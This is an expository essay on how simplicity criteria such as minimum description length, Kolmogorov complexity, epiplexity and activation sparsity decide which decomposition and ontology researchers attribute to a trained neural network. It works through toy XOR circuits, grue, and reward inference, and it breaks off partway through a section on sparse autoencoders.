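# How simplicity criteria decide which ontology we attribute to a learned system

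## Why one computation allows many descriptions

A neural network is a computer program whose working parts nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose its general layout, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs suit the task. The numbers have no labels to show which ones belong together or what any group of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

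A translation of that kind involves two decisions. The researcher chooses a decomposition, which splits the computation into parts and the relations between them. The researcher also decides which variables or concepts the parts stand for, and so attributes an ontology to the system. For a learned system, meaning one whose workings come from training, many decompositions usually fit about equally well, and researchers commonly choose the simplest. A simplicity criterion is a rule that ranks equally well-fitting decompositions by some measure of complexity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which brings standards from the philosophy of science into the field, lists simplicity among the most important virtues for deciding between explanations that are already valid. But "simplest" can mean shortest to write down, fewest parts in use at once, or several other things, and these measures can favor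 different decompositions.

Before comparing the meanings, it helps to see why there is a tie to break at all. A very small network is enough.

### A network small enough to write out

The task is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons are enough to compute it. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The first neuron computes h₁ = max(0, a + b) and the second computes h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). The network's output is h₁ − 2h₂, and we count anything above one half as a 1.

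| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are the multipliers, which are all 1 except for the −2. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers in the two middle columns, and they change with the input.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one of these quantities while the network runs. Ablation is an intervention that removes or weakens a part to see what changes. Setting h₂ to zero makes the four outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network now computes plain "or". A natural conclusion is that h₂ detects the case where both inputs are on and cancels it.

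In larger networks, the conclusion can depend on the ablation method. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked out twelve neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so the answer depended on a steady background signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons held information specific to Paris.

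To claim that h₁ stands for "at least one input is on" and h₂ for "both are on" is to attribute an ontology to the little network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls this adopting a representational lens. On that view, a feature, the usual unit of representation, involves a correspondence between something inside the model and a condition outside it, and the model must use that correspondence to do its task. The second requirement is easy to neglect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BERT, an early language model. A simple classifier can read parts of speech off BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. But when other researchers erased various properties from the activations, they found that how easily a classifier could read a property was not correlated with how much the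 model's task depended on it. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that BERT uses what the classifier finds. A feature also doesn't have to match any concept that people already have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, allows for concepts that form coherent, reusable units inside a network but have no natural human description.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

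Suppose two people agree about what h₁ and h₂ stand for but disagree about the last step. One says the network outputs 1 when the first condition is true and the second is false, and the other says it outputs 1 when exactly one of the two conditions is true. These accounts differ only when the second condition is true and the first is false. None of the four possible inputs produces that case, because both inputs can't be on unless at least one is.

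To tell the two accounts apart, we have to force the missing case. If we run the network on (1, 1) but overwrite h₁ with 0, its value on (0, 0), the output is 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as a 0. The first account predicts this result, but the second predicts a 1. The second account is therefore behaviourally faithful, since it gives the same outputs as the system, but not mechanistically faithful. Mechanistic faithfulness requires a description's internal steps to match the system's own, including when parts are altered.

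This gap also appears in working tools. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of one network layer from that layer's input, while keeping few of its own units active at a time. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. On ordinary random data, they recovered the layer's real units. Olah then made a single input, with its first three coordinates at 1 and the rest at 0, recur in 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a unit that fired on that input and produced the whole correct output by itself, although the original layer does not treat that input specially. The extra unit appeared because it handles a frequent input with fewer active units, so here a preference for simplicity created the false mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful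 Circuits* reports a related error in a toy model whose true mechanism was known, where the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same results.

One might hope, then, that insisting on mechanistic tests would leave a single explanation standing.

### Looking for every explanation that passes

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the field's usual criteria make an explanation identifiable, meaning that exactly one candidate meets them. It uses networks small enough to check every candidate. The XOR network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. That makes 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some and cut the rest, and a computer can check them all.

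They examined two ways of looking for an explanation. In the "where-then-what" strategy a researcher first finds a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that does the job by itself, and then interprets its parts, in this case as logic gates. The score for the first step is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the isolated circuit and the full network give different outputs. The "what-then-where" strategy runs the other way: propose an algorithm, then look for places in the network whose activations behave like the algorithm's variables. (Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call the two bottom-up and top-down.)

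The score for a proposed algorithm is interchange-intervention accuracy. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the activations at the supposed location of a variable with the values they have on the source. Do the same to the variable in the algorithm. The accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

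accuracy = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tried)

In the two-neuron network above, suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1), and we swap only the value of "at least one input is on". The algorithm now has "at least one" true and "both" false, so it outputs 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 2 while h₂ stays at 0, so the output is 2, which counts as a 1. This test is demanding because neither input produces a 1 without the swap. A description that only listed the network's output for each input would make no prediction about the swap.

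Méloux and colleagues found no unique explanation at any stage where they looked for one. Several circuits had zero error, and a single circuit admitted several consistent interpretations. Several algorithms aligned perfectly with the network under swaps, and one algorithm could align perfectly with different parts of it.

There are so many candidates partly because the task is small. XOR has only four inputs, so a candidate has little to get wrong, and six hidden neurons are more than the task needs. *How Far Can Observation Take Us*, a replication with two hidden layers of two neurons, gives limited support to the reasonable expectation that harder tests would eliminate the surplus. Several subcircuits matched the full network on all four inputs, and different circuits tied for the fewest connections, so that criterion did not single one out. Adding noise to the inputs or scaling them well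 beyond their usual range did not single one out either. In one version of the network, the candidate that coped better with noise coped worse with scaling. The sequel, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, used interventions, which put one candidate slightly ahead. But setting neurons outside the circuits to values far from normal broke the agreement between the network and every candidate, including the leading one.

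The same problem occurs in language models. In a second experiment, Yavuz used riddles that take two steps, such as one that leads from The Lion King to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Overwriting twelve selected neurons with their activations from the first step alone usually switched the answer from the villain to the hero. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. Among the riddles that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 cases in three model families. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. A subset that can change an answer doesn't completely explain how the model reached it, but a researcher who had found only one might well have reported it as the place where the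 answer is determined.

### Which disagreements matter

Different descriptions of the same computation are often harmless, because they can be true together. One can describe h₁ as counting the inputs that are on or, more coarsely, as registering whether any input is on. The second description just omits detail. One can also swap the names of a neuron's "on" and "off" states and adjust the gates to match. Barez and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a researcher may explain the same circuit by how it routes information between words or by the algebra of its weight matrices.

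Different circuit diagrams can also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a single task, copying a word from earlier in a sequence, while varying how common the words were. Connections found with one group of words worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These tests suggest that the circuits were not specialised for common or rare words, although they had looked that way. Makou and colleagues suggest that the search procedure draws from a class of interchangeable circuits, so which one it finds is partly a matter of chance.

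Two descriptions really conflict only if they have the same goal and level of detail but name incompatible parts. This can happen if we add two neurons to the small network, r = max(0, a − b) and s = max(0, b − a), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂ + r + s. The outputs are now 0, 2, 2 and 0, which is still XOR. The network gives the right answers with only h₁ and h₂ or with only r and s, so each pair is a circuit with zero error. The pairs share no neurons or concepts, since the first uses "at least one" and "both", while the second uses "a without b" and "b without a". A researcher who stops after finding one pair will attribute an ontology that leaves out half of the computation.

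Interventions can test these accounts. If we run the network on (0, 1) and set h₁ to zero, the first account predicts an output of 0, but the output is 1 because s is still active. An account that matches this result has to include both routes, so it is longer than an account that includes only one. The simplest description of the network's behavior therefore differs from the simplest description of its mechanism.

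Networks that give the same outputs can differ internally because they run different algorithms. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to catch duplicates. From each they generated a hundred networks, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their internal representations. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, networks using different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01. So the question of which algorithm a network runs often concerns a real difference inside the network. Even so, it is hard to tell at the time whether two explanations conflict. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the way small networks learn group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic), and a second team called that explanation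 incomplete and proposed a rival. A third team then found both incomplete and gave a framework that includes both.

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply to their own result, that an explanation may not need to be unique. If it lets people predict and reliably change what a network does, it is good enough, even if a second explanation does equally well. On this view, only someone who thinks that understanding requires a single true account needs stricter criteria. The reply has merit, since engineers use more than one model of the same bridge, but it holds only as far as the testing went. In the small replication, the network trained without noise had rival circuits that agreed on the four standard inputs but behaved very differently away from them, and neither could be trusted there. Joshi and colleagues would keep the pragmatism but also have researchers state the equivalence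 class, meaning the set of hypotheses that the available interactions with the model cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking or weighing.

### The selection rule and its four choices

Most appeals to simplicity in this field fit one schema. Among the decompositions that are faithful to the system within some tolerance, choose the one of least cost. In symbols, with S the system, D a decomposition, E its error and C its cost:

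choose D to minimise C(D), subject to E(S, D) ≤ ε

The schema compares candidates for simplicity only after they have passed the test for faithfulness. Olah separates the two concerns in a similar way and regards a failure of simplicity as the milder one, "more of a tax on how hard it will be to understand things." That is right when the candidates are different wordings of one mechanism. When the candidates conflict, the simplicity measure determines which concepts people will say the system has, and much of the result depends on four choices that the schema leaves open.

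The first is the target, meaning what D describes. If the target is the outputs of the four-neuron network, either pair of neurons is enough and the rule discards the other. If the target also includes responses to interventions, the rule keeps both pairs. A researcher might also choose the activations alone, or the weights, as the target.

The simplicity of D also depends on the language used to write it. Suppose we measure simplicity by counting logic gates, and compare two formulas for XOR. With AND, OR and NOT available, "a or b, and not both" takes four gates, and "a without b, or b without a" takes five. If the available gates are instead OR and a single gate for "x and not y", the first formula still takes four, because AND has to be built from two of the new gates, but the second takes only three. Changing the gates reverses which formula is simpler, even though both still compute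 XOR.

To define accuracy, we have to choose the size of ε, which inputs and interventions count towards the error, and what replaces an ablated part. For example, Yavuz's twelve neurons for capital cities belong in the description if we ablate them by setting their activations to zero, but might not if we use their activations from other questions instead.

The last choice is whether the simplicity criterion counts the complexity of the alignment map, the function that maps internal states of the system to values of the description's variables. The map is trivial in the two-neuron network, where h₁ above zero means "at least one input is on". But the schema also allows complicated maps, and if their complexity isn't counted, a description can be short because the map contains computation that the description omits.

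## Minimum description length and its dependence on a language

Counting gates is a crude way to measure simplicity, and changing the available logic gates reversed which of the two XOR formulas was simpler. Description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed code, is a more general measure. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the explanation that gives the shortest complete message about the data. The result still depends on the choice of language, but counting bits lets us see how large that dependence is.

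### A message in two parts

Suppose we want to send someone a string of 1,000 bits in which 0 and 1 alternate, except that ten of the bits are wrong. Sending the string as it stands takes 1,000 bits. We could instead send a model of the string, followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct it:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

The model here is "repeat 01", which might take 20 or 30 bits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten wrong positions out of 1,000. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 78, so 78 bits are enough to specify the corrections. With a few more bits for the number of errors, the whole message takes little more than 100 bits.

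We have to count the bits in both the model and the corrections, because otherwise we could put the entire string into whichever part we didn't count. Counting both also lets us decide whether to add a rule to the model. Suppose a further rule accounts for eight of the ten errors. Locating the other two takes 19 bits, 59 fewer than locating all ten, so the rule is worth adding if we can state it in fewer than 59 bits. The model becomes less useful as the noise grows. With 100 errors the corrections take 464 bits, and with 500 they take 995, at which point the model and corrections together are longer than the raw string.

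Most models used in practice assign probabilities to data. For these models, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write the second part of the description length as −log P(data | model), so data with high probability under the model take few bits to send.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this idea in the essay "Real Patterns" (1991) to say what it takes for a pattern to exist. A bit map describes data by listing every element. On Dennett's account, a pattern in the data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. This suits interpretability because it allows an algorithm to be present in a network's activations without being a separate physical part. But several patterns can pass the test. Dennett accepted that one observer might use a simple pattern with many exceptions and another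 a more elaborate pattern with fewer, and that no deeper fact need settle which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise. Under MDL, the better pattern is the one that takes fewer bits to describe together with its exceptions, but the number of bits depends on the code.

### The shortest program and the constant

How long is "repeat 01"? To avoid inventing a code for each problem, we can use a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal computer U is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

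K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Different computers give different lengths, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant C such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C for every x.

This is because we can put a translator in front of any program written for the other computer. The translator has the same length however long x is, so C only has to be that large.

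If one file has a gigabyte of incompressible data and another has a megabyte, a constant of a few thousand bits won't change which is more complex. But the constant can matter when two explanations are close in length. Suppose that explanation A takes 300 bits and explanation B takes 340 on the first computer, and that C is 200. On the second computer, A could take anything from 100 to 500 bits and B from 140 to 540, so B might be shorter. The theorem allows a reversal whenever the difference in length on the first computer is smaller than 2C.

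More data won't help if the rivals fit equally well, because each new observation lengthens both messages by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. This is the usual situation in interpretability, where the rivals have already passed the same test of faithfulness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the constant can be arbitrarily large, because someone can always design a language in which a favorite explanation has the code "0". We would like to exclude such languages as unreasonable, but defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

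Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. A researcher who finds a short description therefore has an upper bound on complexity, but for anything as large as a modern network, can't prove that no shorter description exists.

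### Green and grue

Philosophers knew a version of this problem before Kolmogorov complexity was defined. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

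Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In English, "grue" seems more complex because its definition mentions a date. Goodman responded by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". The green hypothesis is shorter in English by the bits needed to state the date, and longer in the other language by about the same number.

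Goodman's own solution was to favor "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have already used successfully in many predictions. That may be good advice for emeralds. But entrenchment concerns the history of human language, so it gives us a reason to describe a neural network in familiar terms and little reason to think that the network computes in them.

### Counting the bits in an explanation

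Researchers have used description length to choose dictionaries of features and to divide a network's weights into mechanisms. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a general account of how it applies to explanations. The network's behavior takes the place of the data, and the explanation takes the place of the model:

L(behavior) = L(explanation) + L(behavior given explanation)

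The first term is the explanation's complexity, and the second is the information needed to correct its mistakes. We have to trade one against the other when data are noisy, but we know a network's function exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues can use the selection rule from earlier, measuring complexity in bits. They apply the rule's error limit to every component the explanation covers, so the explanation has to be mechanistically faithful.

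The complexity of an explanation for a human reader is hard to measure directly, so they bound it from above with a sum that they call the compositional description length:

compositional description length = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to specify the wiring diagram and each component in it. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to say how the components correspond to a given person's concepts. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025) defines compositional representations in a related way, as ones that can express a lot but have a short description as a function of their parts.

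Gauderis and colleagues work through the example of a small linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| Animal and colour outputs share a hidden part | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
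| Separate paths for animal and colour | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

Separating the paths saves 80 bits of representation cost compared with the shared version. Under the parsimony criterion, a change improves the explanation if the saving in representation cost is at least as large as any increase in interpretation cost. Here, separate paths are no harder to understand, so the change is worth making. In other cases, a decomposition might save bits by using components that a person finds much harder to interpret.

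Gauderis and colleagues describe the representation cost as objective and the interpretation cost as subjective. That is right once someone has chosen a code, because anyone who counts the bits will then get the same total, but different codes can give different totals. They remark that the constants in the example matter less than the direction of the inequalities. The third decomposition is shorter than the second however many bits we assign to each weight, box or wire, because it has fewer weights and fewer boxes and wires. But its advantage over the first depends on those assignments. If each box or wire took 75 bits, the single block would take 2,273 bits and the separate paths 2,275, so we would describe the same classifier as one undivided block.

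They propose using this freedom to give short codewords to the kinds of decomposition that researchers expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. An efficient code gives likelier messages shorter codewords, so choosing a code means assuming which messages are likelier. If the code ranks decompositions by how hard they are to interpret, any change that shortens the representation is guaranteed to satisfy the parsimony criterion. The guarantee is correct, but to design such a code we would first need to know which decompositions people find easier, and that was the subjective part of the problem.

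Gauderis and colleagues base their expectation that short descriptions will be understandable on a conjecture by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. The conjecture is roughly that if a system does well because it has picked up explanatory knowledge, people can understand most of its important behavior. The reasoning is that networks often exploit the same regularities people use to understand the task. Compression has often produced readable parts, which gives the conjecture some support. But where a network's concepts have no natural human description, the shortest decomposition might be one of the least readable. None of the formal results require the conjecture to be true. If it fails for some network, Gauderis and colleagues expect the failure to become apparent when nobody can find a shorter decomposition in a code that favors readable ones.

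In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose defining interpretability relative to a user. A model is interpretable under their definition only if, among other things, the user can predict its outputs and reason about models of that kind. For someone who can only reason linearly, the model has to be linear. Sparsity and modularity then matter only because they reduce what the user has to check. Gauderis and colleagues reply that such strict conditions are difficult to apply to a network that nobody designed to meet them, while a cost in bits can measure partial success. Both groups agree that the same decomposition can be a good explanation for one person and a poor one for another.

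### Observers with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A ten-line program that takes a billion years counts as simpler than a page of code that finishes in a second, even though no person or network could use it. Finzi and colleagues therefore minimise the same two-part message over only those programs that can run within a time limit T:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)], among programs that run in time T

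Here |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the possible data X. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the average length of the remaining message. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer can extract within the time bound, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator illustrates the difference. A short program and a short secret seed produce the entire output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer without the time to work out the seed, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

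The time limit can also change which objects appear in the best description. Conway's Game of Life, which Dennett also discussed in "Real Patterns", is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one short rule. An observer with plenty of time can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly. An observer with little time does better to recognise gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid, and to learn what happens when they collide. The second description is longer and has a richer ontology.

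Finzi and colleagues tested rule 54, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, though they have not proved that the Game of Life itself meets their formal definition of this effect. They trained some transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict a later state directly and others to work through the intermediate states. As computation increased, the direct predictors at first extracted more and more structure. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. They say these models had probably learned the short rule and were applying it.

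The shortest description for an observer with unlimited time can still be wrong about the network. An ordinary network does a limited amount of computation on each input. If it can't apply the rule enough times to reach the answer, it isn't getting the answer by applying the rule, however well the rule describes its data. The network may even need concepts that played no part in producing the data. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from tables of transition probabilities and showed the model only part of each table. The program that generated the sequences used the tables directly, but to predict well, the model had to estimate the missing entries from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched what a model that estimated them this way would achieve.

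The network and the reader each have a limited time to compute. Ordinary description length assumes a reader who can compute without limit, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest using epiplexity to model the reader. A description that suits the reader's time limit may not match what the network does within its own.

The measure is still awkward to use. The faster of Finzi and colleagues' two estimates sums how far the training loss stays above its final value. It typically gives a result several times larger than the more rigorous estimate, which takes two to ten times as long to compute. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither provides a signal that takes little compute and that one could train a network against directly. Both also measure the structure in a dataset, so using them to rank decompositions of one trained network would require adapting them.

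### Redundant weights make short messages

Another way to avoid an arbitrary language is to let the network's architecture supply one. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both know the architecture, so the sender only has to communicate the weights. Many settings of the weights give almost the same outputs, and any of them will do. The more room there is for error, the less precisely the sender has to specify the weights:

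L(model) = log (volume of all weight settings / volume of settings within ε of the target)

where ε is the tolerated difference in the predictions.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its error grows with the square of each weight's distance from its best value. To keep the error within a tolerance ε of its minimum, both weights have to lie within about √ε of their best values, so the acceptable volume is proportional to ε and the message length grows as log(1/ε). If the second weight has no effect, the acceptable volume is proportional to √ε and the length grows half as fast. Urdshals and colleagues show that the best tolerance with n data points is about 1/n. For a million data points, the part of the message length that grows with n is therefore about 20 bits in the first case and 10 in the second.

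For networks in general they prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal message length by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here λ is the learning coefficient, which is 1 in the first example and ½ in the second. The whole number m matters much less. A low λ means that the network can change in many ways without doing worse, which is called degeneracy. Earlier theories emphasised how steeply the error rises around the best weights, but in this formula steepness affects only the bounded term. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can match the true distribution exactly. Real language models meet these conditions roughly at best.

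Urdshals and colleagues then compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress. For quantisation, which stores each weight using fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so this agreement also helps check the estimates.

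This is a step towards an objective measure of a network's complexity, but it doesn't determine which ontology we should attribute to the network. Two researchers who divide the same network into different parts will get the same λ. A low value might suggest that the network has found a general solution rather than memorised its training data, but we can't tell from it which variables the solution uses.

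### What simplicity can't say about preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann studied a case in which very different descriptions are almost equally short. They asked whether an observer could infer what a person wants from what the person does. They assumed the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's policy.

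If the pair (p, R) fits, so do these:

- **(−p, −R)**, in which −p is the planner that treats any reward the way p would treat its negative. If the original person tries to get R, this one has the opposite desires and is systematically bad at satisfying them.
- **A planner that ignores the reward** and always follows the observed policy, together with a reward of zero for everything.
- **A greedy planner**, which takes whichever action pays most immediately, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

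The first is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original. The other two can be built from the shortest pair that fits. Applying that pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into either of the strange pairs. Both are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length in any language that can express these steps briefly.

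All these pairs predict the same actions in every situation, so the tie doesn't matter for prediction. One could even regard (p, R) and (−p, −R) as two notations for one mechanism, much as we can swap the names of a neuron's "on" and "off" states. The tie does matter when someone uses the reward on its own, because a machine built to maximise −R on the person's behalf would do the opposite of what the person wants.

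One objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, which nobody concludes physicists should give up. We could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, or with a starting state that contains the whole history and a law that does nothing. The parallel is fair, but physicists can learn about laws by seeing what happens under different starting conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows how the person behaves under all conditions, and the reward is still undetermined.

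A better objection is that the intended pair might itself be the shortest way to produce the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair must be very complex. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. But human behavior is complex too, so these points don't show that the intended pair is longer than the shortest program for the behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Even if the intended pair were the shortest, simplicity wouldn't reliably select it, because its strange rivals would be only a few bits longer and that small lead could disappear in an equally reasonable language.

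Counting running time as part of complexity doesn't help much either. The planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself, so it remains among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy pairs also remain among the simplest if the planner can read the reward function's source code.

Looking inside the system tells us more than watching its behavior. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Alice has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. These two rewards are negatives of each other. If we could read Alice's program, we could see whether it calculates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she calls when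 that chance is high or low. But this works only if the variable that looks like "chance of winning" really stands for that, so we still have to attribute an ontology to the program.

Interventions on a network could rule out some of the strange pairs. If changing an internal quantity changes what the system pursues, a description in which the planner ignores the reward is wrong about the mechanism. The pair with both signs reversed is harder to exclude, because we can map the same internal quantity to −R instead of R and still correctly predict the result of every intervention. To settle the sign, we need something besides simplicity, such as evidence about what the quantity tracks in the world, or what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

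### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, address the prior question of whether to describe a system in terms of goals at all. They start from Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, which explains a system by its mechanics, and the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They define a device as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as a system that pursues a goal with occasional errors. They give each hypothesis a probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicts the system's behavior.

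The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered all rules that depend on the triangle's last move and what is in front of it, and the agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and one unit is about 1.4 bits.

| What the triangle did | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
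|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The results agree with what most people would say. A gap of about 7 units, as in the second row, gives odds of more than 900 to 1 for "agent". The last row, however, uses a version of the agent hypothesis in which goals can change along the way. With fixed goals, the length of the agent description rises to 92.1, and the device description is shorter. Whether the same path is attributed to an agent or a device therefore depends on whether the language has a short way to express a change of goal.

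The distinction between agents and devices becomes weaker still with unlimited computation. A general-purpose language for devices can include an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises running time, so that using the interpreter incurs a large penalty. But then almost anything might look like an agent, because planning time is not penalised under the agent hypothesis. To compensate, they suggest a manual adjustment, such as doubling the length penalty on goals.

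Their method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem mainly because they fix a roughly rational planner and a short list of goals in advance. These are the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and they are easy to justify for a triangle among balloons. The method is also based only on behavior. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. When used without searching through future moves, the network only reacts to the board. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, which is far longer than "it wants to win at Go." The goal is a good summary of how the network plays, but the shorter description is not evidence that the network represents the goal internally or plans how to reach it.

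## Sparsity of activations

Description length counts the bits in every part of an explanation. Researchers who study language models more often use sparsity, which counts only the features active on a given input (the L0). A language model may represent a hundred thousand things, but a single sentence involves few of them, so we have much less to read if we can list just those few.

Individual neurons don't give us such a list, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons. If a layer has 768 activations, we can treat them as a vector in a 768-dimensional space. Each feature has its own direction in that space, and the directions can overlap a little because few features are active at once.

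### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It contains a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

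Here x is the activation vector. The encoder, with weights W_enc and offsets b_enc, computes a score for each feature, and the function σ sets most of these scores to zero, giving f. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its score in f, then adds the results and an offset b_dec to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no offsets, the scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If σ keeps only the largest score, the decoder outputs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs x exactly with one active feature.

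Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

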